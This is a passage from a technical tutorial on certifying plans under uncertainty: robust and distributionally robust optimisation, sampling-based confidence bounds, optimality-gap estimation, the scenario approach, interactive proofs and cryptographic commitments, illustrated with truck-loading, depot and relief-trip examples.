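- 6x + 4y + z ≤ 24.

With uncertain data, checking that a plan is feasible requires a bound over all the data values in the set, which the multipliers provide, instead of a direct calculation. But the adviser has more freedom in proving that no robust plan is better. Every robust plan must be feasible for each value in the set, so the adviser can choose whichever value makes the proof work. In the truck example, that was a weight of 7.

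### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

The shape of the set determines which errors can occur together. The table compares three shapes for the case where each kind of kit can be up to 1 unit too heavy, with fractional kits allowed:

| Uncertainty set | Possible extra weights | Weight constraint | Best load (medical, food) | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | s = t = 0 | 6x + 4y ≤ 24 | 3, 1.5 | 21 |
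| Budget | s + t ≤ 1 | 6x + 4y + max(x, y) ≤ 24 | 2.4, 1.8 | 19.2 |
| Ellipsoid | s² + t² ≤ 1 | 6x + 4y + √(x² + y²) ≤ 24 | 2.27, 1.87 | 18.8 |
| Box | s ≤ 1 and t ≤ 1 | 7x + 5y ≤ 24 | 2, 2 | 18 |

A box allows every coefficient to take its worst value at once. It needs no assumptions about how errors combine, and it keeps a linear program linear, but with hundreds of coefficients it guards against a combination of errors that may never occur. An ellipsoid leaves out the corners of the box, where all the errors are extreme, but it makes the constraint curved. In the antenna example, the design based on the ellipsoid had an unwanted signal of 0.065, compared with 0.110 for the design based on the box. Both designs withstood the same random errors almost equally well.

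Bertsimas and Sim introduced the budgeted set, which lets at most Γ coefficients take their worst values at the same time, where Γ can be a fraction. Linear problems stay linear under this set, so integer programming tools and their proof logs still work.

If the original constraints are curved, even a box of possible errors can make the robust problem NP-hard. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then use a stricter problem that is easier to solve. Every plan that satisfies its constraints is robust, so a certificate based on it is sound. The stricter problem may exclude some robust plans, but for convex quadratic constraints and a box, any plan it excludes would not be robust if the possible errors were π/2 (about 1.57) times as large. Few clients know the size of their errors that precisely, so the exclusion matters little.

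### The chance of breaking a limit

A budget smaller than the number of uncertain coefficients leaves some risk. Bertsimas and Sim proved that if a constraint has n uncertain coefficients, and their errors are independent, bounded and symmetric around the listed values, a plan protected against Γ of them breaks the constraint with probability at most

exp(−Γ²/2n).

For n = 100 and Γ = 25, this is exp(−3.125), or about 4.4%, so protecting against errors in a quarter of the coefficients keeps the risk below 5%. The required share falls as n grows because independent errors partly cancel. With 10,000 coefficients, a budget of 245 (about 2.5%) is enough.

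The true risk can be much lower. Suppose that 100 coefficients matter equally, and a separate coin toss decides whether each takes its highest or lowest value. Favorable errors offset unfavorable ones, so a margin that covers 25 coefficients at their worst values is too small only if at least 63 of the 100 errors are unfavorable. The probability of that is about 0.6%.

But the bound can fail if the errors aren't independent. If one faulty scale weighed every item, all 100 errors could be in the same direction. The plan would then break the limit with probability 50%, although the formula gives 4.4%. The bound also covers only one constraint. Across 100 such constraints, keeping the risk of each below 0.05% is enough to keep the total risk below 5%, but this raises the budget from 25 to about 39.

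Poss (2013) lets the budget depend on the plan. If a plan uses only 16 of the 100 uncertain items, errors in the other 84 can't affect it, and a budget of about 10 keeps the risk below 5%. A fixed budget of 25 would protect such a plan against errors in all 16 items and make it look more expensive than necessary.

The risk of breaking a constraint can be much lower than the chance that the data fall outside the uncertainty set. Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet discuss a set that combines a box with a ball of radius ρ. For independent errors between −1 and 1 with mean 0, the risk of breaking the constraint is at most exp(−ρ²/2), however many errors there are. This bound is 5% when ρ = 2.45. Suppose there are 100 errors, each either 1 or −1. The vector of errors then always has length 10, which is greater than ρ, so the data never lie in the set. The constraint still holds at least 95% of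 the time, because it depends only on one weighted sum of the errors. A client who wants to know the risk should therefore ask how often the constraint could be broken, rather than how often the data could fall outside the set.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

A client who repeats a decision many times may care more about the average cost than the cost on the worst day. The sum-check protocol can verify an expected value for given probabilities, but the probabilities usually come from a limited sample.

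When a plan is chosen for its low average cost in the sample, that average underestimates the plan's true cost on average, a bias called the optimizer's curse. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) derives it in general. Suppose two plans both cost 100 on average, and each estimate is independently 10 too high or 10 too low with equal probability. The lower estimate is 90 three times out of four and 110 otherwise, so the chosen plan appears to cost 95 on average. Each estimate is unbiased, but picking the lower one favours plans whose cost was underestimated.

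Distributionally robust optimisation corrects for this by considering a set of probability distributions, called the ambiguity set, and choosing the plan with the lowest worst-case expected cost. A common choice of ambiguity set is the Wasserstein ball. If we picture two distributions as piles of earth, the Wasserstein distance between them is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. A ball of radius 2 around the sample contains every distribution we can make by moving the sampled values by at most 2 on average.

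Suppose a depot's daily cost is 100 up to a net demand (orders minus returns) of 50, plus 3 for each unit above that. Suppose also that net demand, which can in principle be any number, was 40 on every sampled day, so the mean cost was 100. Changing demand by one unit changes the cost by at most 3, so moving it by 2 on average raises the mean cost by at most 6. The certified expected cost is therefore at most 106 for every distribution in the ball.

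Raising demand to 42 every day would leave the cost at 100. The worst case instead moves a small probability to a much higher demand. The mean cost rises by 5.7 if demand is 240 on 1% of days, and by 5.97 if it is 2,040 on 0.1% of days. A lemma in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) shows that the increase never exceeds the radius times the cost's steepest slope. It reaches that limit if the data are unbounded and the cost stays that steep for extreme values. If the client knows that demand can't exceed 100, the worst case is a demand of 100 on one day in thirty, and the certified cost falls to 105.

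Some other ambiguity sets only reweight the sampled values. In *Sample Out-of-Sample Inference Based on Wasserstein Distance*, Blanchet and Kang (2016) criticise a related statistical method for this restriction. In the depot example, reweighting days that all had a demand of 40 would leave the worst case at 100, whereas a Wasserstein ball allows for a day worse than any in the sample.

If the cost is linear in the uncertain data, the expected cost depends only on their average. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (Bomze, de Vicente and colleagues, 2026) proves that the averages of all distributions in a Wasserstein ball form an ordinary ball around the sample average. The problem then becomes robust optimisation with that ordinary ball as the uncertainty set.

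### How many samples the guarantee needs

If the true distribution lies outside the ball, the bound of 106 may not hold. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) gives a radius for which the ball contains the true distribution with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The result applies to a finite number of samples, provided they are independent draws from the true distribution and extreme values are sufficiently rare. Whenever the ball contains the true distribution, the worst-case expected cost is an upper bound on the true expected cost of the chosen plan.

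If the ball contains the true distribution, the bound holds for every plan at once, including one chosen with the same data, so it avoids the optimizer's curse. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call the bound a certificate and the probability that it holds its reliability. Unlike the certificates for linear programs, this one can be false even if every calculation is correct, because an unrepresentative sample can produce a ball that excludes the true distribution.

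This guarantee needs many samples when many quantities are uncertain. With d uncertain quantities and n samples, the required radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d) when d is more than 2. Halving the radius therefore takes 2^d times as many samples, or 1,024 times as many for ten quantities. A better proof can't improve this rate. As Kuhn and colleagues explain, the error in approximating a general d-dimensional distribution with n points can't shrink any faster, however the points are chosen.

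Gao proposed a weaker requirement. The ball doesn't have to contain the true distribution as long as the worst-case cost over the ball is at least the true cost for every plan under consideration. Under suitable conditions on the costs and the distribution, a radius that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n achieves this, apart from a small error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Halving the radius then takes about four times as many samples, however many uncertain quantities there are. For 10,000 samples of ten quantities, n^(−1/10) is about 0.4, while 1/√n is 0.01.

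Blanchet and Kang had already called the earlier sample requirement pessimistic, but their own results describe the limit of very large samples, while Gao's hold for any sample size. An adviser who relies on Gao's results still has to show that their conditions apply and state the constants in the formula, because knowing that the radius is proportional to 1/√n isn't enough to determine it.

#### A certificate for large portfolios

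Even with a known radius, the best robust plan can be hard to find. Hsieh and Gan (2026), in *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization*, study an investor who divides money among n assets to maximise worst-case expected growth. With N past observations, an exact version of the problem can have N × 2^n constraints. Hsieh and Gan replace the curved growth function with a few straight lines that touch it from above and overestimate it by at most a chosen tolerance η. This gives a linear program of manageable size, whose solution is within η of the best robust value in the original problem.

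In tests with a tolerance of 0.001, the largest error was about 0.00023. A problem with 1,000 assets took 0.13 seconds, compared with 4.6 seconds for an exact method.

This certificate covers the optimisation, but the promised growth can be relied on only if the ball contains the true distribution. In their test on 476 assets, Hsieh and Gan chose a new portfolio each month from the previous month's daily returns, about 20 observations. That is far too few for the original guarantee to hold with a useful radius. They used a range of radii to study sensitivity and didn't claim that any of them was right.

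### Choosing the set and the radius

For physical quantities, the set should come from measurements, tolerances or contracts. For example, a supplier can guarantee a maximum weight per kit. Without such information, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski treated coefficients with many digits as uncertain and simple numbers, such as 1 or ½, as exact. This is a reasonable way to screen a large model, but it would have wrongly treated the medical kit's listed weight of 6 as exact.

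It also helps to work backwards and calculate how much error each plan can withstand:

| Load | Benefit | Heaviest medical kit the load can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 4 medical kits | 20 | 6 |
| 3 medical kits, 1 food kit | 19 | 6.67 |
| 2 medical kits, 2 food kits | 18 | 8 |
| 2 medical kits, 1 food kit | 14 | 10 |

A client who fears a weight of 7 can be protected up to a weight of 8 without giving up any more benefit. Protection beyond 8 reduces the benefit by another 4 units, so it may be better to weigh the kits instead.

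The radius of a Wasserstein ball is harder to choose because it has no direct physical meaning. Gao notes that practitioners often use cross-validation, in which they hold back part of the data, plan with the rest, and choose the radius whose plans do best on the held-back part. This tends to find good plans, but the stated reliability may no longer apply because the radius was chosen for its performance. A sound alternative is to test the final plan on fresh samples, which gives a separate confidence bound.

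Good performance and high reliability can also require different radii. In simulations with ten assets, Hsieh and Gan found that as the radius increased, average growth rose and then fell, while reliability kept rising. In their test on real prices from 2021 to 2025, a radius of 0.01 gave the best return relative to risk. But a radius of 0.001 did worse than both 0.0001 and 0.01, which suggests that one five-year history is too noisy to show which radius is best.

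The adviser shouldn't choose the set alone, because a small set makes the promised result look better and a large one can make the adviser's favourite cautious plan look optimal. The client, or someone independent, should fix the set before seeing the plan and save it with the model. Blanchet and Kang describe a way to share this task in insurance. The insurer supplies its loss data, and the regulator adds stress scenarios, which can include disasters that haven't happened yet. A linear program then finds the highest expected loss among distributions that can include the regulator's scenarios but stay close to the insurer's data.

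### How these guarantees fail

If the set is too small, the plan can fail even though the certificate is valid. Two kits of each kind are safe up to a weight of 8 per medical kit, but at 8.5 the load weighs 25 units, which is 1 over the limit. The guarantee doesn't limit how badly the plan can fail if the data fall outside the set. The damage is sometimes mild, as with the antenna, where designs made for errors of 0.1% still worked well with errors of 2%. A client can test this by simulating errors somewhat larger than the set allows.

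If the set is too large, the plan may be safe but useless. Hsieh and Gan prove that once the radius is at least the largest possible distance between two outcomes, the ball contains every distribution on the allowed range and the data no longer affect the answer. The best portfolio then puts all the money in the asset whose worst possible return is highest. If all assets have the same worst return, every portfolio is optimal, so a certificate of optimality doesn't help the investor choose. It is useful to check whether the robust plan does better in the worst case than a simple plan, such as dividing the money equally.

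The finite-sample guarantees assume that the future follows the same distribution as the sample, so collecting more old data doesn't help if demand has since changed. A client can allow for this drift by increasing the radius. In the depot example, if the true distribution was within 2 of the sample and has moved by at most 1 since then, it is now within 3, and the certified cost rises from 106 to 109. The allowance of 1 is a judgement about the future, because the old sample can't be used to check that it is enough.

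The hardest case is a decision that changes the data. Suppose an organisation samples travel times on a quiet road and then sends all its trucks that way. Even accurate samples would describe the road without the extra traffic. Bomze and colleagues allow the radius to depend on the decision and show how to solve the resulting problem for one class of quadratic objectives. A plan that departs further from past practice could get a larger radius. But the ball is still centred on the old sample, so if the organisation can predict the extra delay, it should put the delay in the model and use the radius only for what remains uncertain. If it can't, it would learn more from a trial with a few trucks than from enlarging the ball.

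## What sampled outcomes can certify

Sometimes nobody can calculate a plan's value, because it depends on roads, weather and people that no formula describes well. A client can still try the plan many times, for real or in a simulator, and use the outcomes to support a claim about its average value. Such a claim comes with a confidence level. For example, a method for finding 95% lower bounds gives a false bound in at most one use out of twenty.

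Suppose the client scores each relief trip from 0 (nothing arrives) to 1 (everything arrives), and the trips are independent and take place under the same conditions. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the average score of n trips is at least t above the plan's true average is at most

exp(−2nt²).

With 95% confidence, the plan's true average score is no more than √(ln 20 / 2n) below its average over n sampled trips. This margin is 0.039 for 1,000 trips, so if those trips average 0.80, the true average is at least 0.761 with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many trips.

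Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores, so a method that uses more information can give a tighter bound. Suppose the client runs 300 trials and none fails. If the plan failed with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^300, which is below 5% for any p above 0.994%. So the client can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of about 7% from the same trials. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure put the failure rate below 3/n with 95% confidence.

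The figure of 0.761 assumes that the client settled on the plan before seeing its scores. If the adviser picked it as the best of 100 plans on the same data, any of the 100 averages could be too high by luck. To keep the total risk at 5%, the client can allow each plan a risk of only 0.05%. This changes ln 20 to ln 2,000, raises the margin to 0.062 and lowers the bound to 0.738. The table gives the bounds, rounded down, for an observed average of 0.80:

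| Outcomes per plan | One plan, fixed in advance | Best of 100 plans | Best of a million plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.677 | 0.605 | 0.510 |
| 1,000 | 0.761 | 0.738 | 0.708 |
| 10,000 | 0.787 | 0.780 | 0.771 |

The bound falls slowly as the number of plans grows, so with enough data it stays useful even after a search through many plans. But the client has to know how many plans the adviser tried, including any dropped early and never mentioned.

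### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the bias that makes the best-looking plan seem better than it is. In the paper's simplest case, three plans have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. With 100 such plans, the average excess is 2.5.

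For the relief trips, suppose each of 100 plans delivers everything on 80% of trips and nothing on the rest, and each is tested on its own 1,000 trials. The standard error of each average is about 0.013, so the highest average will be about 0.83, although every plan's true average is 0.8. If the plans differ, the best one tends to have the highest average and the bias is smaller, as Smith and Winkler confirmed when they corrected some of their simulation results in 2007.

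Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what the client believed beforehand. For example, if true values usually lie around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the estimates' errors also have a standard deviation of 10, an estimate of 70 becomes 60. The adjustment works even for the plan with the highest estimate, but only if the assumed spread of true values is right. An adviser who wants a higher figure can get one by assuming a wider spread.

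A client who doesn't want to rely on such assumptions can test the chosen plan on data the adviser has not seen. *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization*, a 2021 paper on planning clinical trials by simulation, recommends this for its own best-looking design. If 1,000 fresh trips average 0.80, the lower bound is again 0.761, whether the adviser tried one plan or a million. The data stay fresh for only one test, because an adviser who sees a disappointing result, revises the plan and tests it on the same trips is using those trips to choose between plans.

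*Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, distinguishes finding the best option from estimating how good the selected option is, and shows that the optimal correction depends on the decision-maker's aim. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the plans were equally plausible beforehand, the best-looking plan is still the sensible choice, but the client needs an unbiased estimate of its value to decide whether it is worth its cost.

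### How far from the best plan

Even if a plan is known to be worth at least 0.761, another plan could be worth 0.95. To bound the plan's distance from the optimum, the client also needs an upper bound on the best achievable value, which sampling can supply.

Take a minimisation problem, and let f(x, s) be the cost of plan x in scenario s. Let z* be the lowest expected cost of any plan, and x* a plan that achieves it. Now draw n scenarios at random and find the lowest average cost that any single plan can achieve over them, zₙ. Since x* is one of the plans available in this sampled problem, zₙ can't be higher than the average cost of x*:

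zₙ ≤ (f(x*, s₁) + … + f(x*, sₙ)) / n.

The right side averages to z* over all possible samples, so the sampled optimum is at most z* on average. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the problem, so it also works for whole-number decisions and curved costs.

For example, a depot has to order water for the next day. Demand is 10 or 20 pallets with equal probability, each surplus pallet costs 1, and each missing pallet costs 3. Ordering 20 is best, with an expected cost of 5. With one sampled day, the optimal cost is always 0, because the depot can order exactly that day's demand. With two, three and four sampled days, the optimal cost averages 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375. *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (Mak, Morton and Wood, 1999) proved that this average never falls as the sample grows, so larger samples give tighter bounds.

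The simplest way to use this result is to estimate the two sides separately. The client solves many sampled problems to get a lower bound on z*, evaluates the plan on fresh scenarios to get an upper bound on its cost, and subtracts. Mak and colleagues found a better procedure that uses the same scenarios for both:

1. Fix the plan to be tested.
2. Draw a fresh batch of n scenarios and calculate the plan's average cost over them.
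3. Find the lowest average cost that any plan could achieve over the same batch, and subtract it. The difference is the batch's gap, which is never negative.
4. Repeat for m batches, usually 20 to 30. The upper bound on the plan's true gap is the average batch gap plus ts/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the batch gaps and t comes from Student's t distribution (about 1.7 for 30 batches and 95% confidence).

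Suppose the adviser recommends ordering 18 pallets, which has an expected cost of 7 and so a true gap of 2. The client, who doesn't know this, draws 30 batches of four days:

| Days with a demand of 10 | Average cost of ordering 18 | Lowest possible average cost | Gap | Number of batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 8 |
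| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

The average gap is 2.6 and the standard deviation is 2.3, so the margin is 1.7 × 2.3/√30, or about 0.7. With roughly 95% confidence, ordering 18 costs at most 3.3 more than the best order. Much of the difference between this bound and the true gap of 2 comes from the tiny batches. With 40 days in each batch, the average gap would be very close to 2.

The client doesn't have to trust the adviser's solutions to the sampled problems. Each problem is an ordinary optimisation problem, so the adviser can certify its solution with multipliers or a proof log. If the adviser can prove only a lower bound on a batch's optimum, the client can subtract that bound instead of the optimum. The estimated gap will be larger but still valid.

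Sharing the scenarios tightens the bound considerably because a batch that is expensive for the plan is usually expensive for every plan, so most of the sampling error cancels when their costs are subtracted. Mak and colleagues tested both procedures on a freight carrier's problem with about 10^12 scenarios and a cost of about 254,000. The 95% bound on the gap was 2,616 (1% of the cost) with separate samples and 187 (0.07%) with shared samples. Separate samples would have needed to be about 1,300 times as large to match the shared-sample bound. On a much harder telecommunications problem, the bound was 8% of the cost even with 1,000 scenarios in each batch.

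#### Later refinements

Solving 30 sampled problems can take too long. *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs via Sampling* (Bayraksan and Morton, 2009) describes a version that needs only one batch and estimates the margin from the differences between individual scenarios. This version can give too small a bound. Suppose the adviser recommends ordering 10 pallets, and demand is 10 on all four days of the only batch. The plan is optimal for that batch, so the estimated gap and its margin are both 0, although the true gap is 10. Using two batches makes this error less likely, and the paper recommends doing so when solving 30 would take too long and a false bound would be harmful. The paper also gives methods for reducing the bias of small batches and for spreading the sampled scenarios more evenly.

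If the scenarios are a fixed set of past observations, the client has to choose between larger batches and more batches. With 600 observations, 30 batches can have only 20 observations each. Larger batches would have less bias, but there would be fewer of them, so the margin would grow. Lam and Qian (2018), in *Bounding Optimality Gap in Stochastic Optimization via Bagging*, instead draw many overlapping batches from the same observations and average their optimal values. The margin then shrinks with the total number of observations instead of the number of batches. When costs change smoothly with the decisions, the batches can also be much larger. This takes more computing because there are many more sampled problems to solve.

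All these margins assume that averages are approximately normal, so the "95%" is approximate too. Hoeffding's bound, by contrast, holds for any number of samples. Bayraksan and Morton found that the version with many batches tends to be conservative.

### Limits that a plan should rarely break

Samples can also replace the uncertainty set of a robust plan. Suppose the weights and packing times of the kits vary from day to day, and the client has records for 130 independent days. The adviser finds the most beneficial load that would have met both limits on all of those days. How often will that load break a limit in future?

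Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, proposed an early version of this method, the scenario approach. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, later found the best possible general formula. For a convex problem with d decision variables and N independent scenarios, the probability that the resulting plan has a risk above ε of breaking a limit is at most

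Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. With two decisions, 130 scenarios and ε = 5%, the sum is

0.95^130 + 130 × 0.05 × 0.95^129 ≈ 0.0013 + 0.0087 = 0.01.

With 99% confidence, the load has at most a 5% chance of breaking a limit on any given future day. The remaining 1% is the chance that the 130 recorded days were unusually easy.

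The formula holds for any probability distribution of the weights and times, so the client doesn't need to know the distribution. It holds because at most d of the scenarios determine the plan, and removing any of the others leaves the plan unchanged. If we add one more day to the 130, the old load fails on that day only if it is one of the two or fewer days that determine the best load for all 131. Since the days are interchangeable, the probability of this is at most 2/131, or about 1.5%. That limit applies to the average over possible samples of 130 days, and the full formula gives a limit that holds with high confidence for the sample actually drawn.

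Reducing the risk takes many more scenarios than raising the confidence. At a risk of 5%, raising the confidence from 99% to 99.999% increases the number of scenarios needed from about 130 to about 280. Reducing the risk to 0.5% while keeping the confidence at 99% increases it to about 1,300. More decisions also require more scenarios. With ten decisions, a risk of 5% and a confidence of 99.999%, Campi and Garatti's formula requires 581 scenarios, compared with 1,344 under an earlier formula.

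If the client already has a load and only wants to test it, 90 fresh days without a failure support the same claim as the 130 days, since 0.95^90 is just under 1%. Using the same records to design the load and to certify it requires the extra 40 days.

The formula doesn't apply to whole kits, because the problem is then not convex and more than d scenarios can matter. *Probabilistic feasibility guarantees for solution sets to uncertain variational inequalities* (2020) describes an extension to more general decisions, which assesses the risk after the adviser has found the plan. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) applies the scenario approach to policies and bounds the risk that a policy falls short in a new environment. It also allows for sampled environments that are only partly known.

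### Evaluating a policy from old logs

A client may have a long record of outcomes from a policy other than the one the adviser recommends. Suppose a dispatcher randomly sent each truck by the northern road with probability 90% or the southern road with probability 10%. The adviser recommends always using the southern road.

The standard method weights each logged outcome by the probability of its action under the new policy divided by the probability under the old one. Southern trips get a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and northern trips a weight of 0. The weighted average is correct on average, because southern trips are ten times rarer in the log than they would be under the new policy. But weighted scores range from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, so Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 logged trips is 0.39 instead of 0.039. In this simple case, the client can get a narrower margin by averaging only the southern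 trips. With about 100 of them, the margin is 0.12, still three times as wide as for 1,000 trials of the new policy.

The problem gets much worse when a policy makes several decisions in a row. If the two policies differ like this at five successive junctions, only about one logged trip in 100,000 follows the new policy all the way, and that trip gets a weight of 100,000. Analysts often combine the weights with a model that predicts outcomes, which narrows the interval if the predictions are good. If the old policy never took the southern road, the log contains no direct evidence about it, and any estimate depends entirely on a model.

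The weights also require the true probabilities of the old actions. If the dispatcher chose the southern road only in dry weather and didn't record this, the southern trips will look better than they would under a policy that uses the road every day. More logs of the same kind would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

### An adviser with more data than the client

So far the client has had to collect enough data for each claim. An interactive proof with an adviser who has far more data can sometimes reduce the amount the client needs. In such a proof, the client checks the adviser's statements against a small sample of its own. Verification is impossible if the client has no access to the distribution (Herman and Rothblum, 2024, *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*).

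*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies how to verify prediction rules. It calls its model PAC verification, after the "probably approximately correct" theory of learning. A client can easily estimate how often a proposed rule is wrong, using Hoeffding's inequality. It is much harder to find out whether an error rate of, say, 15% is excellent or very poor compared with other rules of the same kind.

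The adviser can help by proving that no rule does much better. Suppose the rules predict that a trip will fail if rainfall is above some cutoff, and the adviser proposes a cutoff of 25 mm, which is wrong on 20% of days. As evidence, the adviser states two facts:

- on 10% of days, rainfall is below 20 mm and the trip fails
- on 10% of days, rainfall is above 30 mm and the trip succeeds.

A cutoff of 20 mm or more is wrong on every day in the first group, and a lower cutoff is wrong on every day in the second. Every cutoff is therefore wrong on at least 10% of days, so the proposed rule makes at most twice as many errors as the best cutoff. The client needs only a modest sample to check the two percentages.

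For a family of rules with d separate cutoffs, Goldwasser and colleagues show that a client can verify a rule to within about a factor of 2 with roughly √d samples. Finding such a rule without help takes roughly d samples, even with the same factor of 2 allowed. With 10,000 cutoffs, verifying therefore takes about a hundredth as many samples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct families of rules for which verifying a rule takes about as many samples as learning one, even with a prover's help.

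Herman and Rothblum cover a much wider range of claims, such as how varied a population is or how close its distribution is to a stated shape. If there are N possible outcomes, checking many of these claims alone takes close to N samples. Their four-message protocol reduces this to about √N for the client, though an honest adviser needs about N. For a million possible outcomes, √N is 1,000, but the number of samples also grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so an allowed error of 0.1 multiplies it by about 100. The protocol works for any property that a computer can decide in polynomial time from a full description of the distribution. Its soundness relies on a standard cryptographic assumption about hash functions, so an adviser with unlimited computing power might be able to cheat.

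Even √N samples may be more than a client can get. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) considers a buyer who wants evidence that a seller's data are worth having. The buyer needs about √N samples for a proof that the data are uniform, meaning that every outcome is equally likely. But buyers rarely want uniform noise, and the paper shows that proving the data are not uniform takes only a constant number of samples, however large N is.

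A seller can give a buyer evidence that data are far from uniform by playing a guessing game. In each of 20 rounds, the buyer secretly tosses a coin to choose between a real record and a uniformly random one, sends it to the seller, and asks which it is. The seller passes by answering correctly at least 15 times. If the data are uniform, the seller can only guess, and passes with probability 2%. If the data are so far from uniform that an informed seller is right 90% of the time, the seller passes with probability 99%. The buyer uses about ten real records.

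Other recent work changes what the client can do or whom it can ask. Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, study a client with little data who can also request samples from a chosen part of the distribution. *Refereed Learning* (2025) gives the client two competing provers, at least one of them honest, and uses each to check the other's claims about an opaque model. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) addresses the risk that the client's questions and final decision reveal private information in its sample. These results are theoretical, and the proofs cover specific kinds of claims, so a client can't yet apply them to an arbitrary AI recommendation.

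### When the samples mislead

Most bounds in this section assume independent samples. Suppose the 1,000 relief trips took place on 20 days, and the weather decided whether all 50 trips on a given day succeeded or failed. The client then has only 20 independent outcomes. The margin grows from 0.039 to 0.27, and the lower bound drops from 0.761 to about 0.53. Treating each day as a single outcome is a simple and safe correction if the days are independent.

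Rare disasters may not appear in the sample at all. If a plan gains 1 unit on most trips but loses 2,000 with probability 0.1%, its average value is about −1. Yet 74% of the time, 300 trials will include no disaster, and the plan will appear to gain 1 unit on every trip. Hoeffding's inequality remains valid here, but its margin depends on the full range of possible outcomes. With losses of up to 2,000, the margin for 300 trials is about 141 units, which is too wide to be useful. Showing that a disaster has a probability below one in a million takes about three million trials without one, so for such risks the client usually needs an argument about causes as well.

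Stopping when the results look good also invalidates the confidence level. An adviser could restart the count after every failure until 300 trials in a row succeed. A plan that fails 2% of the time would pass this test after about 21,000 trials on average, which may take only seconds in a simulator. The client can prevent this by fixing the number of trials in advance. To check the results ten times along the way, it can allow each check a risk of 0.5%, which raises the margin at 1,000 trials from 0.039 to 0.051. The same problem affects estimates of the optimality gap. As Bayraksan and Morton warn, a search that keeps sampling until the estimated gap is small enough needs special rules for sample sizes and stopping.

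Results from a simulator certify only how the plan performs in the simulator. Suppose the simulated probability of any event is within 5 percentage points of its real probability. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, then differs by at most 0.05 between the simulator and reality, so a simulated lower bound of 0.761 supports a real one of 0.711. Extra simulated runs can't reduce this 0.05 allowance, which needs to be justified with real data. An ambiguity set around the simulator's distribution is another way to allow for the difference. A hundred real trials give a margin of 0.12 without any assumption about the simulator, so even a small real test is a useful check on a large simulated one.

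An adviser who chooses the trials can make almost any plan look good, for example by running 2,000 trips and reporting the best 1,000, or by testing only in good weather. This is easy to hide in a simulator, because an adviser who knows the random seed, the number that determines all the simulated events, can search for a plan that happens to do well with that seed. The client should therefore choose the scenarios or the seed after the adviser has fixed the plan, and count every later trial, including those that crashed or that the adviser considers unrepresentative.

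## Proving that a stated procedure produced the answer

A client can choose a simulation's random seed after the adviser has fixed the plan, but still has to trust that the adviser ran the agreed simulator with that seed. To check this, the client needs evidence for a claim of the form "program P, given input x, produces output y". Proving such a claim doesn't show that the recommendation is good, since an adviser could prove that a program recommended two kits of each kind even if it recommends that load whatever the data.

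Sometimes the procedure matters in its own right. If a housing agency allocates flats by lottery, no allocation is better than another, and the outcome is fair only if the agency really ran the lottery it announced. Similarly, *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fairness audit of an AI model is no guarantee if the provider then answers with a different model.

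A client may also depend on the adviser running a promised algorithm. An approximation ratio, for example, protects the client only if the adviser ran the algorithm that has it. Companies that sell access to AI models can save money by using a smaller model without telling clients, rounding the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) more coarsely, or reusing an old answer to a similar request. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that clients can't detect these substitutions from the text alone if they are rare.

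The simplest check is to run the program again. For this, the client needs the input, enough computing power, and the program itself, which must always give the same output for the same input. Cryptographic proofs are for cases where at least one of these requirements isn't met, for instance because the input contains medical records that the client can't see.

### Commitments and succinct proofs

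A commitment fixes data without revealing them. The prover runs the data through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, and publishes the string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string, so the prover can't swap the data later. If the truck's weight limit were secret and the adviser hashed the number 24 on its own, a client could hash every number from 1 to 100 and find the match. To prevent this, the adviser attaches a long random number to the limit before hashing.

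To commit to a million numbers, the prover can build a Merkle tree by hashing each number, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one string is left. The prover can later reveal any single number along with about 20 strings, which let the verifier recalculate the hashes from that number up to the final string.

Many proof systems use a polynomial commitment. The hidden numbers define a polynomial, and the prover can later prove its value at any point the verifier picks, without revealing the numbers.

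A succinct proof is much shorter than the computation it covers and takes much less work to check. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, though the claim itself can be revealing. A zkSNARK is a proof with both properties that the prover sends in a single message. The "AR" stands for "argument", meaning that soundness holds only against provers who lack the computing power to break the cryptography.

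### From the output back to the input

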